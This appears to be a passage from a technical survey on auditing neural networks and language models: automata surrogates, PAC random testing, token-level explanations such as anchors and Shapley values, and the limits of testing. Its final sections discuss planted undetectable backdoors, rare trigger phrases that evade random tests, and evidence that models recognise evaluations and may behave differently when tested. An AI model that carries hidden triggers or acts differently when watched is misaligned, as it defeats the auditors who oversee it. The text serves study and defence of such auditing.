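Sequences of prices or sensor readings have an infinite alphabet. Sorting the numbers into a few ranges makes the alphabet finite, but then the surrogate can't compare two numbers in the same range. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large and infinite alphabets by overapproximation, a technique from program analysis that replaces exact values with larger sets containing them. Its method learns from recorded sequences instead of queries. Its first comparison with other methods uses the Tomita grammars, which have only two symbols.

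Hong and colleagues use register automata. A deterministic register automaton is a DFA with a fixed number of registers, each storing one number. Its transitions can compare the current number with the registers and constants, and can copy the current number into a register. They can't do arithmetic, so the automaton can check that a price rises every day, but not that it rises by 2 percent every day.

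Their main example is a rule that recognises an upward trend in prices when each peak is higher than the previous peak and each trough is higher than the previous trough. The automaton uses three registers to store the last trough, the last peak and the previous price. It accepts the sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8, which has peaks at 5 and 9 and troughs at −1, 3 and 6. If the final price were 3 or lower, the fall from 9 would reach the previous trough and the automaton would reject the sequence. Its acceptance is therefore robust to any change of less than 5 in the final price.

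A program can calculate this margin for any register automaton. The smallest change that flips the answer moves numbers to, or just past, one of finitely many boundary values, so the program can find it as a shortest path in a finite graph. The running time is polynomial if the number of registers is fixed, but grows exponentially with that number.

Hong and colleagues tried three ways of finding the automata on 18 artificial languages: an L\*-style learner, a constraint solver and a random local search. The L\*-style learner recovered 15 languages exactly, each within 30 seconds, but failed on the three languages based on price trends. The local search could handle all 18, though its automaton for one language was only 79 percent accurate. The successful automata had between two and seven states and one or two registers.

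### Does a robust surrogate mean a robust network?

Hong and colleagues test agreement and robustness together. Their procedure draws 600 sequences and sends the surrogate back for revision if it disagrees with the network on more than 30. Wherever the two agree, a program looks for a nearby sequence on which the surrogate's answer changes. If there is one, the tester submits it to the network:

- If the network's answer changes too, the two sequences prove that the network is not robust there.
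- If it doesn't, the surrogate is wrong about the nearby sequence, and the learner uses it as a counterexample.

A surrogate that passes has two guarantees, each with 95 percent confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, it agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of the sequences drawn from D. The other guarantee limits how often the surrogate is fragile. For a radius r and m test sequences,

$$\Pr_{w\sim D}\big[\,S(w)=M(w)\text{ and }S\text{ changes its answer within }r\text{ of }w\,\big]\le 1-\delta^{1/m}$$

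For m = 600 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.5 percent. The procedure allows up to ten rounds of revision, and splitting δ equally among them raises the limit to 0.9 percent. The 90 percent figure needs no such correction, because a surrogate that is wrong on 10 percent of sequences has only about a 6 in a million chance of passing a single round.

A robust surrogate doesn't certify that the network is robust, because the network may behave differently from the surrogate on nearby sequences. Suppose a network gives the same answers as a perfectly robust surrogate, except that it flips its answer whenever the fractional part of the last number lies between 0.500 and 0.501. If the last numbers are spread out smoothly, the two disagree on only about one sequence in a thousand. But changing any sequence's last number by less than 1 can flip the network's answer, so the network isn't robust anywhere. Hong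 and colleagues originally described a robust surrogate as a certificate of the network's robustness, but a later version of the results describes these cases more cautiously, as ones with a "PAC-accepted surrogate".

That version covers two networks, an LSTM and a transformer, for each of the 18 languages and for one task with images of handwritten digits. With five measures of distance, this makes 190 runs:

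| Distance between sequences | Robust surrogate | Network proven non-robust | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the last number | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Sum of all changes (Manhattan) | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| Number of changed positions (Hamming) | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Insertions, deletions and substitutions (edit) | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Dynamic time warping, which allows stretching | 0 | 38 | 0 |

The 142 proofs of non-robustness are reliable, since the tester confirmed each one on the network, but they don't necessarily reveal a fault. One of the languages consists of all strictly increasing sequences. Changing a single number can break the pattern, so a network that has learned this language perfectly can't be robust under the Hamming distance. A run also ends at the first confirmed pair, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

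### Other surrogates for transformers

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) applies the internal search of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. It uses the transformer's activations just before the output layer in place of a recurrent network's state, so the method needs more than black-box access. It also gives no ε or δ.

Three one-layer transformers were trained on each of seven languages over two symbols, using sequences of length 32. For six of the languages, the extraction recovered the exact target machine in 17 of 18 runs. The exception was a transformer that had not learned its language, the words that start with 1, well.

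The seventh language was parity, the set of words with an odd number of ones. The transformers were right for only about the first 17 symbols of a 100-symbol word. Two of the three extractions still finished within a quarter of a second. On average, the three extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about 50 percent of the last ten positions. The search probably stopped too early because it starts with the shortest words, on which these transformers follow the rule. A random test on 100-symbol words would very likely have exposed the problem.

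Adriaensen and Maene also found that transformers trained only on valid sequences do not learn to recognise when a sequence can no longer become valid. If this also holds for larger models, a surrogate that describes only valid inputs omits the model's least predictable behaviour.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, consider transformers too different from recurrent networks for direct extraction. A transformer processes all symbols at once, so it has no state that changes from one symbol to the next. They trained BERT-type transformers on formal languages, used an intermediate model to approximate how a transformer's summary vector changes as a word gets longer, and extracted a DFA from that model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA then reflects the intermediate model's states rather than the transformer's own, and that the intermediate step is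 unnecessary.

This dispute doesn't affect a random test, which compares the final DFA directly with the transformer. Zhang and colleagues also compare the two directly, but they measure fidelity as the share of a dataset on which the answers match, and they don't state an ε or δ.

Another approach is to choose surrogates that suit what transformers can learn. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, propose short programs in a language called C-RASP, which can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. To check balanced brackets, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts a word if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal. It rejects `())(` because, although the final counts are equal, there are two closing brackets and only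 one opening bracket after the third symbol.

A C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced at any depth and whether a word has more a's than b's, and no DFA can do either. C-RASP can't express parity, which a DFA can compute with only two states, but transformers also fail to learn parity in practice. Other researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express every language that a transformer can learn from short words and apply correctly to longer ones.

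Jiang and colleagues learn the programs from labelled examples by local search and check their properties with existing verification software. Learning and checking took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, although no algorithm can settle every such question about every C-RASP program. A black-box transformer could supply the labels, and a fresh random test would then give the program the usual guarantee. (For transformers that output numbers, Agarwal and colleagues propose the weighted automata discussed in the previous section.)

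### How far is this from a deployed language model?

The transformers in these studies are far smaller and simpler than deployed models. Adriaensen and Maene extracted machines from transformers with a width of 16 and roughly 3,200 weights. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned earlier is about 2.5 million times larger, and some deployed models are larger still. Hong and colleagues used transformers with two to six layers, widths of 64 to 128 and sequences of at most 50 numbers. Da Silva and Yovine's transformer reads only two symbols.

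Size matters only if queries are slow or a small surrogate is not close to the model. Each query to da Silva and Yovine's transformer took so long that they had to loosen ε and δ from 0.005 to 0.05, and the hybrid learner still needed 13,594 queries. At one second per query, that would take almost four hours, even though the alphabet had only two symbols.

Language models also output text rather than a yes or no. A tester can turn the text into a yes/no answer, for example by recording whether the model refuses a request. But if the model samples its words at random, it may refuse the same request one time and not the next, and L\* can't handle such contradictory answers.

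The random test works at this scale if someone proposes the surrogate by hand. For example, an auditor might suspect that a language model refuses exactly those requests that contain a word from a certain list. If the rule correctly predicts the model's behaviour on each of 60 fresh requests drawn independently from a named distribution, the usual guarantee holds at ε = δ = 0.05. None of the extraction methods described here has yet found such a rule in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

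## What can be guaranteed about the explanation of a single prediction?

Explaining why a language model refused one request doesn't require a surrogate that covers every request. Random tests can check such an explanation even when no small automaton approximates the model well. The tester still has to choose a distribution over altered versions of the request, and that choice often determines the result.

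### Which tokens are enough?

Suppose a model M assigns a label to a sentence w. A set C of tokens from w is a probabilistic sufficient reason for the label if the model usually gives the same label when we keep those tokens and resample the rest:

$$\Pr_{z\sim R(\cdot\mid w_C)}[\,M(z)=M(w)\,]\ge\tau$$

Here w_C stands for the kept tokens in their positions, R is the replacement distribution from which the other positions are filled, and τ is the required probability. The probability on the left is the precision of C.

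In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call such a set an anchor. In one of their examples, a recurrent network labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is {"not", "bad"}. To test an anchor, their program randomly replaces the other tokens with tokens of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, and checks whether the label changes. They set τ to 0.95.

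An auditor can repeat this test with fresh replacements. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating the precision to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\cdot 0.05^2} = 737.8$$

or 738 altered sentences. (The 2 in the logarithm covers errors in both directions. Guarding against only one takes the 600 tests calculated earlier.) If 720 of the 738 sentences stay positive, the estimate is 97.6 percent, and the bound guarantees a precision of at least 92.6 percent. The exact binomial limit supports a precision of at least 95 percent as long as no more than 26 of the 738 labels change. If no label changes at all, 59 sentences are enough.

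Finding an anchor takes longer than testing one. The search by Ribeiro and colleagues starts with no tokens and adds one per round, keeping the ten most precise candidates. It draws more sentences for candidates that are hard to tell apart, and accepts a set once the lower confidence limit on its precision exceeds τ. The search always ends, because the whole sentence is trivially an anchor. However, the published algorithm uses the same δ in every round, so the chance of accepting a set with precision below τ may exceed δ. Testing the final anchor on a fresh batch of sentences solves this.

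Ribeiro and colleagues write that the network will predict "positive" with probability at least τ if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad". The test supports a narrower claim because it uses only altered versions of one short sentence, which differ from inputs such as a long review containing both tokens.

Unlike most work on formulas and automata, the paper also tests its explanations on people. Twenty-six students predicted a model's answers to new questions about two photographs, and could decline to answer. After seeing one anchor, they were right on 93 and 99 percent of the questions they answered, compared with 58 and 76 percent with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear approximation near the input. But they answered fewer questions with anchors, 32 and 27 percent compared with 72 and 54 percent with LIME.

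### How replacements change the answer

A toy classifier calls a review negative if it contains a bad word without "not" directly before it, or a good word with "not" directly before it. It calls every other review positive, including "this movie is not bad", where the first three tokens never affect the prediction. Suppose that tokens are replaced with similar ones. The replacement for "not" is "not" again 20 percent of the time. The replacement for "bad" is a good word 30 percent of the time, a bad word 50 percent and a neutral word 20 percent. The last column uses made-up figures for a language model that fills the gaps and is more likely to produce "not good" than "not bad".

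| Tokens kept | Delete or mask the rest | Similar tokens | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 54% | 65% |
| "not" | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| "bad" | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| "not", "bad" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deletion and masking each produce only one altered sentence per set of tokens, so a single query is enough to check whether the set is sufficient. But the smallest sufficient reason is then the empty set, because the classifier labels an empty review positive. With the other two methods, both tokens are necessary at τ = 0.95.

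Deletion and masking can also produce different inputs. Deleting "only" from "not only good" leaves "not good", whereas masking it keeps the two words apart. Filling the gaps with a language model produces more natural sentences, but the model can restore what the tester removed. If a classifier depends only on the token "Angeles", keeping "Los" may seem sufficient because the language model nearly always puts "Angeles" back.

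Large models are also sensitive to the type of change. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered programming tasks given to six language models. About 85 percent of the generated programs still passed the original tests after the researchers deleted 90 percent of the prompt's tokens, but 56 percent passed after they injected jargon. Masking a descriptive function name lowered the pass rate by up to 20 percentage points, regardless of how much of the prompt remained.

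### Can an explanation be provably short?

The Anchors search can miss short explanations. Suppose a model reads 20 symbols, each a or b, and accepts if the first and last are equal. Those two symbols determine the answer. But if the search keeps one symbol and replaces the rest uniformly at random, the precision is exactly 50 percent, whichever symbol it keeps. All 20 symbols therefore tie, and a search that adds the most precise symbol first may include all 18 irrelevant ones.

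Blanc, Lange and Tan point out this weakness in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) and propose a different rule. Their algorithm adds the symbol that, when fixed, makes the answer least sensitive to random noise. If noise redraws each symbol with probability 0.1, the answer in the example changes 9.5 percent of the time. Fixing the first symbol lowers this rate to 5 percent, while fixing one in the middle has no effect on it. The algorithm therefore picks one of the two end symbols, and then the other.

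In effect, the algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree. The tree may be too large to write down, but all the explanations are consistent with it. Before returning a set of symbols, the algorithm tests the set's precision by random sampling and reports failure if the precision is too low.

Blanc and colleagues prove that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, the explanation their algorithm returns has a precision of at least 1 − ε. Its size depends on ε, δ and the average size of the smallest set that fixes the answer with certainty, but not on the length of the input. Here δ covers both unlucky samples and inputs for which the method fails. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even roughly approximate the size of the smallest such explanation for every input. Allowing failure on some inputs helps the algorithm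 avoid this known hardness result.

The theorem assumes binary features and uniformly random inputs, so it doesn't cover natural language. Its limit on the size of an explanation is also very large. For the example above, with ε = δ = 0.1, the exponents in the proof give a limit of more than 10⁵⁸ symbols, ignoring constant factors. The explanation need not grow with the input, but it isn't guaranteed to be readable. Allowing some errors may help more in practice. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found in tests on 50 images of handwritten digits that giving up a little certainty made explanations much simpler.

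### Shapley values for tokens

A sufficient reason doesn't say how much each token contributes. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the model's output among the tokens. Let v(S) be the model's average output when we keep the tokens in S and resample the rest. Now add the tokens to an empty sentence in random order. The Shapley value of token i is the average change in v when it joins:

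$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\,\big]$$

where S contains the tokens that came before i. For the toy classifier, let the output be 1 for positive and 0 for negative, so the table above gives v. With similar tokens as replacements, "not" raises v from 0.54 to 0.70 if it comes before "bad", and from 0.20 to 1 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.16 and 0.80, which is 0.48.

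| Token | Delete or mask | Similar tokens | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| "bad" | −0.50 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

A long sentence has too many orders to try them all, so programs sample some. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applies Hoeffding's inequality to this. If the changes caused by a token lie in a range of width r, the number of random orders needed to estimate its value to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is

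$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If the output is between 0 and 1, adding a token can change it by −1 to 1, so r = 2. Estimating one token's contribution then takes 2,952 orders at ε = δ = 0.05, four times the 738 above. For the estimates of all tokens in a 20-token sentence to be accurate at once, we divide δ by 20, which raises the number to 5,348 orders. Each order takes 21 queries, one for the empty set and one after each added token, for a total of about 112,000 queries.

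Practical tools use far fewer samples. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021) shows an explanation based on 20 samples, which took 380 passes through the classifier. If the output is a probability, 20 samples guarantee a token's value only to within 0.61, though the actual error may be much smaller than this bound.

Small Shapley values require many more sampled orders if the error has to be small relative to the value. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) notes that a percentage error requires replacing ε with ε times the value. Estimating a value of 0.01 to within 10 percent would take about 7.4 million orders.

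### Accurate is not the same as faithful

The sampling bound limits only the distance between an estimate and the true Shapley value. The values in the last table have no sampling error, but the value of "bad" still ranges from −0.50 to 0 depending on how we replace the missing tokens.

Even with a fixed replacement method, a Shapley value can mislead readers about how much a token matters. When we replace tokens with similar ones, "bad" has a value of −0.02, yet replacing it while keeping "not" changes the label 30 percent of the time. The value is close to zero because adding "bad" first lowers the output and adding it after "not" raises it by nearly as much, an interaction that a single number per token can't represent.

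*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proves that Shapley values for weighted automata can be calculated exactly, and so without sampling error, in polynomial time. (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to model predictions.) The result requires inputs from a Markovian distribution, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. The algorithm represents kept and missing symbols as patterns such as #b#a#, where # marks a missing symbol, and builds automata that sum over all patterns of the same size at once.

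One can calculate the exact values by hand for the two-state DFA that accepts words containing an a. For the word cba, with replacements uniform over {a, b, c}, the values are 0.47 for a and −0.09 each for c and b. The values for c and b are negative because these symbols occupy places where another a might have appeared.

The proof also assumes that every symbol has a positive probability of following every other. This excludes a model of an online shop in which some pages don't link to each other.

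The automaton's exact values may not be close to those of the network it approximates. The values depend on words that share some symbols with the input, and such words can be as rare as the regions discussed earlier. Among words of 20 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, only one in 1,024 matches the input in ten given places. A certificate for the automaton therefore guarantees little about the network's values.

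### Is the explanation stable?

Many tools turn an attribution into a short list by keeping the highest-scoring tokens. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines a stability rate for such lists. The model first makes a prediction with every token outside the list masked. Up to r of the masked tokens are then revealed, with every such selection equally likely, and the stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same.

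The tester samples N selections and counts how often the prediction survives. By Hoeffding's inequality, N = 150 is enough to estimate the survival rate to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, whatever the length of the text or the attribution method. Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, which means that no selection changes the prediction. But if all N samples agree, the theorem only bounds the share of selections that change it. With N = 150 and the same confidence, that share is at most 1.5 percent, so there may still be a single token that flips the prediction.

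Choosing selections uniformly also favours large ones. Suppose ten tokens of a 40-token text are on the list, and r = 5. About 82 percent of the selections then add exactly five tokens, and only 0.017 percent add exactly one. The stability rate could therefore be close to 100 percent even if adding any one token alone changed the prediction.

A stable list may not lead to the original prediction, because the definition compares the altered inputs with the masked sentence, not with the full one. Suppose a tool explains "this movie is not bad" with the list "bad". The toy classifier labels the masked sentence negative. For r = 1 there are five selections, including the empty one, and only adding "not" changes the label. The list is therefore 80 percent stable, even though it leads to a different label from the full sentence. A tester should also check that the masked and full sentences get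 the same label, which takes two queries.

Jin and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa on 10,653 items from six tweet classification tasks, keeping the top quarter of the tokens. They compared four attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, with a random choice of tokens. For image models, LIME and SHAP were the most stable and all four methods beat the random choice, but for RoBERTa the methods were harder to tell apart. So a high stability rate on text is weak evidence that an attribution method has found the important tokens.

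An older approach can guarantee that adding any small set of tokens to an explanation won't change the prediction. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) replaces the classifier with a smoothed one that averages predictions over many partly masked copies of the input. If each copy keeps a token with probability λ, the guarantee can cover at most 1/(2λ) added tokens, or two for λ = 0.25. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which tends to be less accurate. Jin and colleagues found the older guarantees competitive on RoBERTa for small numbers of added tokens, but only with very heavy smoothing (λ = 0.125).

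*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) examines a different kind of stability in an adapted Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its attributions use gradients, so they require access to the weights. Coverage, the share of cases in which a set of predicted labels contains the right one, fell steadily from 0.886 to 0.811 over five months of changing data, so only the early months met a threshold of 0.88. The explanations were harder to certify because their instability stayed at or above the limit of 0.20 however much data was used to adapt the model, and it varied widely between runs. This is one experiment on a small model, but it shows that a certificate for predictions need not extend to their explanations.

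### Auditing explanations from outside

So far, the tester could query the model on any altered input. But a rejected job applicant, or a group of them, sees only real decisions and the company's explanations, and the company may have an interest in making its decisions look fair.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses how well an auditor can check such explanations. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor receives random inputs with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how many of the rules often disagree with the model inside their regions.

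An auditor can check an explanation only against other inputs in its region. If the smallest region has probability λ, the number of inputs needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this lower bound and give an auditing procedure that needs about as many.

Regions can be extremely small when inputs have many features. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, either a linear rule is wrong on at least a sixth of its region, or the region has a probability of at most 3^(1−d), which is less than one in a billion for d = 20. With tolerances of 0.01 and a region of this size, the lower bound implies that about 84,000 inputs are too few in the worst case. For d = 100, 10⁴⁰ inputs are too few.

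*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports this negative result for explanations with a constant label, such as anchors. The theorem by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, such as a person's weight, so it doesn't directly cover text. Text has the same problem, though. If one review in a million satisfies an anchor, an auditor needs about 59 million random reviews to find the 59 required for a clean test. The theorem also doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no region or rule to check.

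Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and suggest giving them its parameters or training data. But black-box access may be enough to check a single explanation. An auditor who can choose the inputs can draw 59 from inside the region, however rare it is, and compare the model's predictions with the rule. This works for anchors because a program can generate altered sentences. Checking is harder if the explanation is supposed to hold for real job applicants, because the auditor then needs realistic applications from a region where real ones almost never occur.

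## Which limits can random testing not remove?

An auditor who knows which rare inputs matter can generate them and test the model there. When nobody knows where to look, the auditor has to hope that a random input hits the fault. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on inputs drawn from D, it escapes m independent tests with probability

$$(1-p)^m$$

Suppose a language model misbehaves whenever a request contains five particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five random tokens match this trigger with probability (1/50,000)^5, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. A request of 100 random tokens has 96 places where the trigger could start, which raises the probability to about 3 × 10⁻²².

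| Probability of the behaviour | Escapes 60 tests | Escapes a million tests | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | practically never | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | practically never | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 37% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 3 billion |
| five-token trigger | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 10²² |

At a billion random tests per second, finding the five-token trigger would take about 300,000 years. Some five-token phrases are common in real requests, but someone who plants a trigger can choose one that nobody writes by accident, and then use it as often as they like.

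Rare faults matter even without an attacker if the model has many users. Certifying a tolerance of ε = 0.0001 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a disagreement, yet this tolerance permits an average of 100,000 disagreements in a billion uses. More generally, after m tests without a disagreement, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that the error is at most about 3/m, so N uses may bring up to about 3N/m disagreements on average. To push this bound below one, the tester needs more than 3N tests, or over three times as many queries as the users will ever send.

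### Can a cleverer search find a planted trigger?

Guided tests find some faults that random words miss, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no query-based search can work in general. They prove that a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier. This hidden mechanism lets the holder of a secret key change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. In their example, a bank has a supplier train its loan classifier. The supplier then sells applicants small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that guarantee approval.

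The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. Without the key, a tester who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly compute even one input on which they differ. Someone who has seen many altered inputs still can't make a new one. The result assumes a secure signature scheme and a tester with realistic computing power.

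The PAC guarantee still holds, but it doesn't protect the bank from the supplier. A surrogate that describes the original classifier well on D also describes the backdoored one well there, because altered inputs practically never occur in D.

Seeing the weights may not help either. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights and the training data. The developer uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs rely on further hardness assumptions, and it is not known whether they extend to other popular training methods.

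*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. Such an attacker labels some examples according to a secret trigger condition, and the model learns from them to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the training and get an equally accurate recogniser. So if a condition is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either. Kaneko tested two conditions that depend on a secret key, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for the learnable condition, while both stayed at chance level for the other.

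However, the defender needs examples that contain triggers. An auditor can label an input by querying the model, but random inputs will almost never contain a trigger. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply such examples by itself. The result also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

### Why not check exactly?

Three results, each relying on different assumptions, show why it is difficult to replace the random test with an exact check.

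Agarwal and colleagues state that, in the worst case, any black-box method for verifying a property on all strings up to length n needs a number of queries proportional to the number of those strings. They give no proof, but a short argument supports the claim. If the verifier leaves one string out, the model might violate the property on exactly that string, and the verifier would get the same answers as if there were no violation. Choosing the queries at random hardly helps, since a verifier that has queried half of all strings still has a 50% chance of missing a single violation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of length up to five.

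This bound assumes that the verifier knows only the model's answers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest restricting verification to sets of inputs with a compact symbolic description, such as a regular language. That helps only if a program can also analyse the model, because the missing-string argument applies to any set of inputs. The bound does not apply to a PAC test, which tolerates a small share of violations.

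Another limit applies when someone has recorded examples but can't query the model. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) prove that if certain cryptographic problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard, then no efficient algorithm can learn every DFA from random labelled words under every distribution. This holds even if the algorithm only has to reliably do slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its answer takes.

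This is consistent with the finite-class bound, by which 1,325 random words are enough for DFAs with ten states over three symbols. The bound covers how many words are enough to determine a good DFA, but not how long it takes to find one. L\* avoids the difficulty because it chooses its own membership queries. An auditor who receives only a log of past answers can't choose queries, though some DFAs may still be easy to learn from the log.

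Exact comparison is impossible in general, even with full knowledge of the network. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every PDFA and every recurrent language model that uses ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), whether the two are equivalent. Their proof uses a PDFA with a single state that, at each step, either adds another *a* or stops, with equal probability. The network gives the same probabilities while it simulates a computer program in its internal state, but changes them if the program halts. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

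The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision and strings of any length, so it doesn't apply to real computers, where a network has finitely many states. The problem is still EXP-hard when string length is limited, so some cases take exponential time. But the proof measures the length limit by its number of digits, so it covers limits like 10³⁰ symbols and doesn't show that short strings are hard to compare.

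Marzouk and de la Higuera also study networks whose string probabilities add up to 1. A program can then decide whether any string's probability differs between the network and a probabilistic automaton by more than a chosen amount. It goes through the strings until those left over are too improbable to matter. With a limit on length, the problem is NP-hard, even for a network that stores its numbers in two bits. (Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem.)

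The network in this last proof has no memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic (a symbol can lead from one state to several others), so the proof doesn't apply to PDFAs. The automaton's probabilities encode a logical puzzle, and for a puzzle with 100 variables the largest difference between automaton and network is only about 10⁻⁴⁰, so the proof doesn't show that differences large enough to matter in practice are hard to find. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* points to a similar contrast between comparing two DFAs, which takes polynomial time, and comparing nondeterministic automata, which is PSPACE-complete and so at least as hard as any NP problem.

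These results still allow a tester to estimate how often a surrogate and a model disagree, but not to turn that estimate into a general proof that they never do.

### What does the proof assume about the model?

The bound (1 − ε)^m comes from multiplying the chances that each test misses a fixed set of disagreements. It is useful only if users' later inputs come from the same distribution and go to the same model. Real systems can violate these assumptions in several ways.

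If the model gives different answers to the same request, it and the surrogate have no fixed set of disagreements. We can repair the proof by counting the model's random choices as part of the test. The error is then the probability of a disagreement over both the request and those choices, and the model must make fresh choices for every query. But a surrogate with fixed answers can't eliminate the error on such requests. If the model refuses a request 90 percent of the time, a surrogate that predicts a refusal is wrong about that request 10 percent of the time.

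The chances of passing each test can be multiplied together only if the tests are independent. Suppose that 60 log entries consist of six groups of ten near-copies. A surrogate with a 5 percent error rate then passes all 60 tests about 74 percent of the time, instead of 4.6 percent, because the entries provide only about six independent tests. A similar problem arises if the model stores information from earlier queries, since its answer to one test may depend on the previous ones. Starting a new session for each test helps if the model keeps no memory between sessions.

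A provider may update the model without telling the auditor, so the tests may not all concern the same model. If the provider replaces the model after 40 of 60 tests, only the last 20 apply to the new one. A surrogate that is perfect for the old model but wrong on 5 percent of words for the new one would then pass all 60 tests 36 percent of the time. If the update comes after the last test, the calculation is correct, but the certificate describes a model that is no longer in use. An auditor with the weights can record a digital fingerprint of the file, but one with only query access has to trust the provider or keep testing.

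The hardest assumption to check is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If it can distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones, the test measures only its behaviour during tests, and running more tests doesn't help. The earlier bounds for a change of distribution don't help either, because the two kinds of input don't overlap in the features the model uses to distinguish them.

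Evidence suggests that language models can often recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, and a human baseline scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but it is unsafe to assume so.

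An auditor can prevent the model from answering test cases differently by sampling from answers it has already given to real users, because it gave those answers before anyone chose the sample. This only works if the provider supplies complete and accurate logs.

### What can a proof from the weights add?

A program with access to a model's weights can sometimes prove how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention layer and, judging by its dimensions, 8,320 weights. The researchers found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most.

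This understanding shortens the proofs. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences, made from the same numbers but with at most three different ones, it is also right on the original sequence. A program therefore has to check far fewer cases. More aggressive proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst about whatever these leave out. The average results are:

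| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Same, without a trick for combining error terms | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Crude approximation of the path that bypasses attention | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The result in the first row can be established with queries alone, since there are only 16.8 million possible sequences. Random testing also gives a higher lower bound on accuracy than the shorter proofs do. If the model makes one error on 1,000 random sequences, the exact binomial limit guarantees an accuracy of at least 99.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

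Unlike random testing, the proofs have no failure probability. The second proof also shows which sequences the answer must be right for, so no trigger can be among them. It leaves up to 4.7 percent of the sequences (about 790,000) unproven, and those could include a trigger.

The last row shows the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Small approximation errors in different parts of the network may mostly cancel out, but unless researchers understand why, their proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the errors all add up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work extended such proofs to modular addition and other group operations, but that researchers still write them by hand, which makes larger models difficult to handle.

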